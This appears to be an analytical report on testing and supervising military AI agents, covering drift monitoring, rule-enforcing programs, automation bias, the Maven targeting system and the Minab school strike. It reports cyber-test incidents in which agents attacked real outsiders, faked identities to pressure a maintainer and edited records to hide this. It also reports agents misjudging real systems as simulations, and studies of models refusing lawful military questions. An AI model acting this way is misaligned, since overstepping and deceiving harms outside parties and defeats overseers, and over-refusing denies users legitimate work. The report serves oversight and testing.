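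| Testers can examine the messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effect | The chosen distortions may miss the real ones |
| Testers can follow an error through the group | Plant known faults | Well-formed but false content is hard to catch |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the group | Monitor coordination and tool use | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

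The idea of a bounded mission comes from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself and then test it within those limits. A navy could likewise approve the warship agent for tracking merchant ships with at least two working radars and no more than 50 contacts. A success rate would then apply to a known set of conditions. However, wartime conditions are harder to specify than driving conditions, and an enemy could disable a radar to push the agent outside its limits. Before approval, tests would therefore also need to show that the agent recognises when it has left those conditions and hands the map back to the crew.

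Checking an agent's steps can catch failures even when its final answer is correct. A tester could require the agent to consult a different type of sensor before it merges two tracks, then search its log to confirm that it did. An agent that skipped this step and guessed correctly would fail the test. Because the test examines actions instead of wording, it still works when the agent phrases its reports differently. Judging whether the agent chose a sensible sensor is harder, and language models that grade such choices have the weaknesses already described.

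### Rules that the agent cannot override

Testers can also narrow the problem by restricting what an agent may do. A separate program between the model and its tools checks each requested action before it takes effect. In the battle scenario, a rule might forbid moving any screening unit within two hours of an attack without the commander's approval. The program checks the unit, its task and the time against the rule and blocks any order that breaks it, whatever reasons the model gives.

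If a small, fixed program checks the agent's actions against a rule, the commander can rely on a claim about that program as well as one about the model. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a program enforces its rule, which they cannot do for a language model's judgement. The proof covers only the rule as written, so an agent forbidden to move the screening unit might still reassign the fuel trucks that unit depends on. The commander wants the agent to protect the main attack, but that rule is too vague for the program to check.

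Another approach, called a behavioural contract, requires the agent to obey a rule with at least a stated probability. This suits rules that software cannot enforce exactly, but the probability needs to be very high. An agent that complies 99.9 percent of the time and takes 1,000 relevant actions a day will break the rule about once a day.

### Comparing the agent with a frozen copy

To detect undeclared changes to an agent, testers first need to know how much its behaviour varies when nothing has changed. They run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the spread of results. Once the agent is in service, monitors check for behaviour outside that spread.

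A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. Suppose the rate at which the warship agent checks a second sensor falls by half a percentage point a week. A monitor that compares each week only with the last will find no large change, even though the rate will be ten points lower after 20 weeks. The monitor therefore also needs to compare each week with a fixed baseline.

Engineers can detect changes in the agent's behavior by comparing it with a frozen reference copy. They preserve the agent as it was when certified, including its starting memory, and periodically feed the copy a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. In the radar example, the copy would still query the escort's radar on about 90 percent of doubtful contacts, while the fielded agent would do so on about 20 percent. If the runs are independent, showing about ten contacts to each would give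 an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent with the same probability would take about 200 contacts each. At ten doubtful contacts a day, collecting enough would take about a day for the large change and nearly three weeks for the small one.

Comparing the fielded agent with the copy can show that they differ, but not which one is right. If the escort's radar had broken, the fielded agent would be correct to avoid it. The replayed inputs may also be incomplete, because the copy may request a radar report that the fielded agent never requested and nobody recorded. And the navy must keep the original model running, which may be difficult if a commercial supplier has retired it.

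Once testers know that the agent's behaviour has changed, they can look for the cause by altering one memory at a time. For example, they could delete the note about the unreliable radar from a copy of the fielded agent and repeat the runs. If the query rate went back to 90 percent, the note would be a very likely cause. If the agent had thousands of unlabelled notes, testers might not know which to try.

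Testers need to do a similar search across designs for groups of agents. Ten design choices with three options each give 59,049 possible arrangements. Testers can try every pair of options in about 15 arrangements if they assume that failures come from one or two choices at a time. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this assumption for agents. They also advise retesting the group whenever an agent joins or leaves, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

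### When test evidence should expire

If test evidence can go out of date without a declared change, the decision to field an agent cannot be final. Richard and colleagues propose setting a condition for when the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. The evidence could expire on a set date, after an event such as the addition of a new tool or coalition partner, or after a measured change in behaviour.

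Other industries offer partial models. Nuclear plants undergo periodic safety reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a limited range of future changes to a medical device in advance, so the maker doesn't need new approval for each one. An armed force could similarly approve an agent for six months, allow new map data during that time, and require another test before anyone connects a new weapon system. Advance approval works only for foreseeable changes, so it would not have covered the note about the radar. The study therefore adds changes in behaviour as a trigger for retesting.

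### How well the study supports its conclusion

Most of the study's 26 documents are formal guidance, which tends to leave out what experienced testers do on the range. Richard and colleagues recognise that such informal practice, like classified work, may already fill some gaps. One interviewee described efforts to log agents' tool calls in full and check them against rules, so parts of the proposed remedies already exist somewhere. Because the researchers chose interviewees through personal contacts, the interviews can't reliably show how common such practice is.

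A deeper weakness is that nobody has measured how much agents undermine each assumption, which could vary greatly. An agent with a fixed list of tools, no helpers and no memory beyond one session would do little to undermine several of the eight assumptions. Agents that do one narrow job may be close to this. The argument applies fully to an agent with all seven properties, so it is partly a reason for caution about which agents to buy.

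People also violate these assumptions. A watch officer remembers last week, chooses whom to ask and never gives exactly the same answer twice, yet navies certify officers and trust them. This is a good reason to think that some changing systems can be tested. But navies have long experience of how officers fail, and officers differ from one another. If fifty ships use the same model, one kind of misleading report may affect all fifty in the same way. Officer certification, with its limited duties and regular re-examination, is a useful pattern for agents, but navies do not yet have the experience with agents that makes an officer's certificate trustworthy.

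### What continuous testing repairs

To keep test results current, software engineers use DevSecOps, in which developers, security staff and operators share an automated pipeline that tests every change and releases it in small steps. Under a continuous authorisation to operate, officials give standing approval to the pipeline and its monitoring instead of approving each release separately. Test results then have less time to go out of date, and testers can often trace a fault to one recent change.

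This works well for declared changes, such as a new model, instruction or tool. Suppose the current version of an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and testers want an 80 percent chance of noticing if a new version succeeds only 85 percent of the time. They would need roughly 700 independent runs of each version. METR has found that about 1,000 runs take one to two weeks, which suggests that a well-equipped team could test one type of task within a month. The timing matters because the Pentagon's rule is that it should field new models within 30 days. Covering dozens of tasks, or writing enough realistic scenarios, would be much harder.

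Developers can reduce retesting by isolating critical software. The Department of Defense recommends this so that minor changes need only light testing. For an agent, developers could leave the program that blocks forbidden actions unchanged when they update the model. The model itself is harder to separate into parts, because a new version may behave differently on every task.

The pipeline is less useful for checking that systems work together. Schmidt and colleagues, who favour faster software delivery, describe an experiment in Project Overmatch, the US Navy's networking effort, in which a capability reached users quickly but proving that it worked with other systems at scale was slow and complex. They also consider the tools for automating realistic tests immature. The simulator for the F-35 fighter became a model for such work, but only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000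 of the aircraft. The Department of Defense's guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids that do not, so an agent that only recommends targets or plans falls outside it, although other Pentagon guidance covers AI more generally.

Changes to an agent's memory are the clearest example of what an ordinary pipeline misses, because the agent can save a new note without triggering the tests that a new release would. Engineers could extend the pipeline by copying the fielded agent's memory every night and running the standard tests with the copy. This would probably have revealed the neglected radar on day 4 or 5. Nightly copying would be difficult on a ship with a poor connection, and test scenarios that take place in different waters might conflict with the agent's memory of its real position.

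Someone would still have to decide how much change is enough to withdraw the agent from use, which Richard and colleagues consider a primary unsolved problem. A monitor that checks 20 measures a night at the 5 percent significance level will raise one false alarm a night on average. At the 0.1 percent level, it will raise one about every 50 nights, but it will need more data to detect a real decline, and the agent will stay in use while the data are collected.

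## Whether agents keep within their orders and people can supervise them

Commanders need to know whether an agent keeps within its orders, and a monitor that only counts completed tasks would not detect an agent that completes them by forbidden means. An agent may do things nobody authorised, such as using a password it found on an allied network. It may also refuse a lawful order, or change its priorities because it has misread the commander's intent. Armed forces rely on human supervisors to catch all of these failures, so the supervisors need testing as well.

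### Agents that went beyond their task

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during cyber tests. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and compromised accounts on other services. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, have published more about how often such incidents happened.

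AISI ran a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
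| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The 21 percent is a rough figure even for this exercise, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs are spread across five models, which leaves far too few runs per model to show that any of them reliably keeps within its orders.

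AISI's settings also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and given no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, the prompt mistakenly implied that the agent could not solve the exercise without going outside it. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

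Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents across seven runs. An outside company had built the exercises, and the prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A Mythos 5 agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An agent running on Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. A third agent, running on an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

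These incidents can produce very different rates. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The first rate mainly reflects how rarely an agent met both an open connection and an outside target worth attacking, while the simulation rates show what the models tended to do when they met them. A commander needs both kinds of rate to estimate how often an agent will overstep. For example, an agent that meets such an opportunity in one task out of 1,000, and takes it 30 percent of the time, will overstep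 about three times in 10,000 tasks.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to operational failures, because the agents' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. But it later concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. When the researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the agent still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

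AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It reports that in simulated reruns the model frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is a problem for armed forces because they test agents in exercises designed to resemble real operations, and an agent may treat a live network as one more exercise. Investigators also cannot rely on the agent's own written account to learn why it acted.

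### What the cases imply for military agents

The laboratories' rates do not apply to most military work. Their agents had orders to break into computers and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that drafts travel orders is not told to break into computers and does not have the tools to do it. Army Cyber Command's agents may also run on quite different models, since the Army has deliberately avoided commercial frontier models for them, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. A less capable model might find fewer ways around an obstacle, but the Army has not published tests of how well its own models keep within limits.

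ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack agent, is much closer to the test conditions. An offensive agent presumably cannot use filters that block cyberattacks. According to the programme's project page, as reported by Help Net Security, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", although operators could set what it attacks and where at the start. The agent would then have to stay within those limits on its own. In the programme's documents, neutralising a target includes disabling it permanently or deleting it, so an agent that went outside its limits could do irreversible damage.

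None of Anthropic's prompts listed the systems that the agents were allowed to attack, and the Opus 4.7 agent treated the real company as a permitted target partly because it could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the agent went ahead much less often. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent in command and control will use whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander granted it. Clear written limits therefore help, including for defensive agents, but a separate program needs to enforce them because a 30 percent violation rate is still high.

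In ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, says that about 600 organisations connect to the US intelligence community's top-secret network. He argues that without defined limits, one system's actions could spread across all of them. His point about connected networks holds, though his summary of the incidents at AI companies is too sweeping. He describes agents that broke out of containment and exchanged information with each other, but Anthropic found no coordination between its agents, and a configuration error had let them out.

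### What record would show that no agent has strayed

Lt. Gen. Eubank's statement in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed has some support. Besides the daily human checks, an agent must pass a job qualification before it joins a mission, and in August Eubank said the command had let none of its agents "assume risk on their own behalf", according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. These controls are stricter than those AISI had in July.

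The statement could still mean either that the agents never tried to exceed their limits or that they tried and were stopped. Eubank credited a "tight framework" in which the agents are "only allowed to do so much", The Vanguard USA reports. The difference matters because Eubank wants to loosen the guardrails step by step. If the framework has blocked, say, 50 attempts to open forbidden files, loosening it could turn some of those attempts into breaches. The command could show whether the agents have tried to exceed their limits by publishing a count of blocked requests.

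People may also have missed unauthorised steps. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Six months is about 125 working days, so even if checking took a tenth of that time, each two-day job would need more than 12 days of checking. The reviewers therefore probably check samples or conclusions, and either method could miss such a step.

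Laboratories have sometimes been slow to notice what their agents were doing. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when the security team spotted traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. One type of monitor, which reads an agent's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that the systems were simulated.

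Even if a search would catch every incident, finding none would not show that the rate is zero. SC Media reports that 17 groups of agents scan the Army's network daily. If they had done so for 100 days with no incident found, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to three incidents per 100 days, or about one a month. If the checks would catch only half of all incidents, that limit would double to about one every 17 days.

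A convincing record of agents keeping within their orders would define what counts as a violation and state how many actions the agents took, what share of the logs people examined, and how many planted violations the reviewers caught. Testers could also leave a password in the sandbox that agents are forbidden to use, and count how often they use it. About 300 independent trials without a violation would put the violation rate in that situation below 1 percent.

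### Refusing lawful requests

AI companies train their models to refuse many requests about violence, weapons and terrorism, which military staff deal with every day. Two studies from 2026 measured how often models refuse military questions, and their results differed widely.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who looked for realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of them and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 percent and deflected another 12.8 percent by changing the subject or giving only a generic reply. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7 percent, the most of any general-purpose model.

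All of the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the military models in the comparison and benefits if general models look unsuitable, but these results don't favor the company. Its EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 percent of the questions, almost the same share as the OpenAI model it is based on. Its EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7 percent, slightly fewer than DeepSeek R1. A buyer can't assume that a model sold for military use will refuse less than a general one.

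Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions, but the researchers had reviewed them to avoid violent content that might trigger a model's filters. One question still asks what limits apply to an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians.

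Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. Neither study estimates how often a model would refuse a working staff's questions, because that depends on what the staff asks. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of sensitive questions and 1 percent of the rest. If one question in 20 is sensitive, it refuses about 6 percent of all questions. The same model would be nearly useless to a special forces team that asks mostly sensitive questions.

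The tests also scored refusals differently. ARMOR 2025 counted any output that did not match option A, B or C as a refusal, so a badly formatted answer could be counted as a refusal. This may partly explain why DeepSeek R1, which readily answered questions in the veterans' test, refused questions in nine of ARMOR's twelve categories. FitzGerald and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I can't", then had a second model classify only the replies that contained such a phrase. A refusal worded differently would therefore count as an answer.

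Both studies count every refusal as a failure. That suits their lawful questions, but a commander also needs an agent to refuse unlawful orders, such as a request to plan an attack on a working hospital that has no military use. A model that answered everything would get a perfect refusal score in both studies. A better test would pair each lawful request with a similar unlawful one and report the refusal rate for each kind.

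A soldier who gets a plain refusal can look elsewhere for the answer. A deflection is harder to notice, especially when one agent receives it from another. If an agent responsible for strikes returns a page of general advice instead of an answer, the coordinating agent may paste it into a plan that looks complete.

### Changed priorities

Refusals and break-ins leave evidence that a reviewer can recognise, but a new list of priorities may not. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events change. An agent that reorders priorities for several headquarters exercises control, even if nobody decided to give it that power. Richard and colleagues report that testers have no standard measure for distinguishing sound adaptation from drift away from the goal. In one study they cite, agents with high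 overall success rates could still recover poorly when the user's goal changed partway through a conversation.

Matched pairs of scenarios can help testers tell whether an agent departs from its orders only when it has good reason. Suppose an agent has orders to protect a bridge first and a supply depot second. In half of the runs, a reliable report warns of an attack on the depot. In the other half, a similar report describes routine traffic there. One agent puts the depot first in 90 percent of the runs with a warning and 5 percent of those without. Another does so in 90 percent of the runs with a warning and 60 percent of those without. A tester who used only the runs with a warning would give both agents the same score, although the second often puts the depot first for no good reason.

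In service, a commander has no matched run to compare with the agent's actions. The commander could instead require the agent to cite the report behind each change, and hold the new orders until a separate program confirms that the report exists and arrived before the change. This check would not rely on the agent's explanation of its motives, which the cyber incidents showed to be poor evidence. An officer who knows the commander's intent would need to judge whether the report justifies leaving the bridge.

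### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues draw on decades of research on human operators to list what that officer needs to be an effective safeguard. The officer needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it performs badly. The officer also needs the authority and time to intervene, and a manageable number of things to watch.

Agents make the last two conditions especially hard to meet, because an agent's output can grow much faster than the number of staff. Suppose two officers review 120 proposed reassignments of units an hour, which gives them a minute for each. If the fighting intensifies and the agent proposes 360 an hour, they have 20 seconds for each, about as long as officers reportedly spent on some targets in Gaza. In studies of remote supervision, the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well people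 take over, and it often matters more than experience.

An agent's explanations might help officers decide faster, but evidence on their effects is mixed. Greater transparency tends to improve operators' awareness and accuracy, though some designs add to their workload. Explanations can also increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer sound plausible.

Supervisors pay less attention to a more reliable agent because they find fewer errors. Suppose an agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and officers catch 80 percent of its errors, so 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong and get through. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 2 percent, but the officers relax and catch only 40 percent of the errors. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get through then rises to 1.2 percent, slightly more than before the upgrade.

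Psychologists have measured in laboratories how often people miss problems that an automated system fails to catch. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do a simulated flying task while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers noticed about 33 percent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 percent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. Those without it responded to 97 percent of the events they were watching for, while those with it responded to 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to point out.

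Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

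This suggests that a short introductory course might be the wrong amount of training, but the experiment can't establish that because it compared different people at one time instead of following people as they learned. The participants were also members of the public who didn't face danger or a court martial. Officers might check more carefully because they answer for the outcome, or less carefully because they are tired and have often seen the system work.

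### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado even though its human crew had the authority to hold fire. Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Both cases show that a person's presence guarantees little when the other conditions for supervision fail.

The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of an equipment fault, and the Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery had no working link to its battalion headquarters, which might have known it was not a missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats instead of false alarms. They followed the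 rules for self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The crew therefore had authority but poor information and very little time. Workload does not seem to have been the main problem, so a second operator looking at the same screen might have made the same decision.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers expected. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very low error rate can be dangerous. If the system had mistaken one sortie in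 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. The true figure would depend on how many flights passed within a battery's range.

Slower decisions would also have carried risk, because a crew that waits to be sure about a real missile may die. Iraq did fire missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, and the Patriots engaged them. Better identification equipment and a link to headquarters would have given the crew more information without making them wait.

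### What an approval rate means

Officials may cite a high approval rate as evidence that people trust an agent for good reason. But as Richard and colleagues point out, approvals rise both when the agent improves and when approving becomes a habit. Two staffs that each review 100 recommendations could report the same rate:

| | Attentive staff | Inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 98 | 90 |
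| Flawed recommendations | 2 | 10 |
| Flawed recommendations rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Flawed recommendations approved | 0 | 8 |

Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it. Those records would show what the officers noticed, but testers also need to know what the officers missed. Both staffs in the table rejected two recommendations for good reasons, so their records might look alike.

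Planting recommendations with known flaws can show whether staff review an agent's recommendations attentively, just as it can test an automated grader. Given 20 flawed recommendations, attentive staff would reject all of them and inattentive staff about four. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers then find mistakes more often. During live operations, however, somebody must make sure that no planted order reaches a unit.

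Army Cyber Command has a reason to run such a test. Ceder reports that the command's governance board decides whether an agent may go on to do a task unsupervised, and the agent's record under human review is an obvious basis for that decision. If the reviewers have stopped looking closely, the board will see few corrections and may approve an agent for unsupervised work when it still needs correcting.

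## What field trials and operations have recorded

Records of past use can help a board decide whether an agent may work unsupervised if they include the number of uses, a verified outcome for each use, the conditions at the time, and a comparison with the same job done another way. Most public figures from recent wars include at most the number of uses, and many omit that too.

Judging how well a drone's guidance works takes more than a count of claimed hits. Suppose a brigade announces that its machine-guided drones destroyed 200 vehicles in a month. Its log lists 500 launches, so the success rate is at most 40 percent. Footage from a second drone confirms 150 of the hits, but 30 of those were on decoys or wrecks, which leaves 120 successes, or 24 percent. That average might combine 35 percent on clear days with 10 percent under jamming. If crews with ordinary drones managed 22 percent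 against the same kinds of target on the same days, the guidance added very little.

Evaluators also have to check each outcome independently of the system, because software that mistook a decoy for a tank may well report that it destroyed a tank.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The largest recorded use of AI in targeting is the American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command ran it with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. The platform combines image recognition, software that merges data from more than 150 sources, tools for managing target lists, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Staff can also build agents on it, but there is no public report that a language-model agent chose targets in Iran by itself. RTÉ reported that Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans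 would always make the final decision to shoot.

Two widely repeated figures from the campaign are about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. The first comes from a Washington Post report in March that relied on three people familiar with the system. OODA Loop quotes the report as saying that the military "leveraged" Maven to strike 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority. Later summaries merged the two statements. OODA Loop's own summary says Maven and Claude found and prioritised 1,000 targets, and Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many. The original report supports only the weaker claim that software suggested some of the targets and helped staff handle the rest.

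The second figure is better sourced. A White House accounting of 8 April listed more than 13,000 targets, over 2,000 of them connected with command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days", as Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports. The article's subheading gave the figure as 13,000 airstrikes, although one target can take several strikes. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations then said that 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance" showed how useful the systems are.

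Both numbers measure activity. A target counts once a weapon hits it, even if it was the wrong target, so the first day's total presumably includes a school. The count also covers several functions that can fail separately. According to a Guardian report cited by The Decoder, Maven also recommends weapons, based on stocks and past performance, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. To judge the weapon recommendations, an analyst would need to know how often the recommended weapon destroyed its target, which can't be worked out from the total of 13,000.

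Usage figures are even weaker evidence of reliability. During the campaign, classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, and users at one point consumed about 20 billion tokens a day. An agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time, so a surge in tokens could partly reflect failures. The same caution applies to usage figures for the Pentagon's office tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that fewer than half of the department's employees use AI and that the quality of the work is still an open question.

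The counts support a claim about speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, while Kane and Chaudhry say only that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two estimates probably use different baselines, but either would be a large gain. After three weeks the campaign was still striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Officers are unlikely to have relied on software that kept crashing or produced obvious nonsense, but it could still have passed on plausible errors, since those would not have slowed them down.

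Nobody outside the government can match the software to the results. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed, and the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples from the war. It is also unclear which language model did what. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* describes an official's statement that Grok, a different model from Anthropic's, had contributed to 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets. If so, Anthropic has no outcome data it could use to improve or defend its model, which took part in the campaign.

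### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. This is the only strike of the campaign for which the public has a fairly detailed account of the software's role.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that the school had its own website and that online maps labelled it as a school. American records still classified the site as military. The Week also reports that a Pentagon inquiry in March preliminarily found that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

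Officials involved in the full investigation later described it to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of small failures:

- An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database.
- Staff loaded the site into Maven under its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
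- Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
- Preparing the target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars, took several minutes.
- Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's reporting wrong and said human error probably caused the strike, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Former military officials also blamed people rather than AI. They told Semafor that Maven had received outdated data curated by people, according to Air Force Times.

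These accounts can be reconciled. If Maven had no function for checking the age of its data, it worked as designed, and the people who relied on it for that check made a mistake. Testing the software alone would have found nothing wrong, but testing the deployed system, with staff working at the planned pace and a few outdated records hidden among current ones, could have shown that everyone thought someone else was checking.

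Palantir has since added software that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. A buyer would also need to know how many outdated records it misses. Sankar says that a job that once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Any of the 50 might have recognised a playground, so the new process is as safe as the old one only if the software or the remaining person catches the errors those 50 would have caught.

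Analysts could have checked the first day's list manually. Comparing each of the 1,000 sites with a recent satellite image, at five minutes per site, would have taken about 83 hours, or a little over one eight-hour day for ten analysts. The school's painted walls made it more distinctive from above than some other sites.

The official findings remain unpublished. Investigators had nearly finished the report months earlier, but in October officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would require its release. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published its own findings, which the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the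 Minab strike and a strike in Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. It judged the conduct of the United States and did not measure how well any software performed.

Minab therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Two harmful strikes among 13,000 targets would be a rate of 0.015 percent. That is a minimum, because investigators looked closely only at strikes that drew attention. To estimate the true rate, the Pentagon could pick 300 targets at random and have people outside Central Command check what stood at each location. If they found no wrong targets, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 percent, which would still allow up to 130 wrong targets in the campaign.

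The Pentagon sometimes verifies outcomes. In a report that Congress requires, it acknowledged that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If a similar report on Iran also identified which targets Maven had suggested, it would be the first public record to connect the software with results.

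### A before-and-after comparison in Somalia

Even a complete list of targeting errors in Iran would need a baseline for comparison, because people made such errors long before Maven. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. The closest thing to a public comparison comes from Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Maven gained language models years later. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, and The Intercept compared the two years on either side of that date in 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

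| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

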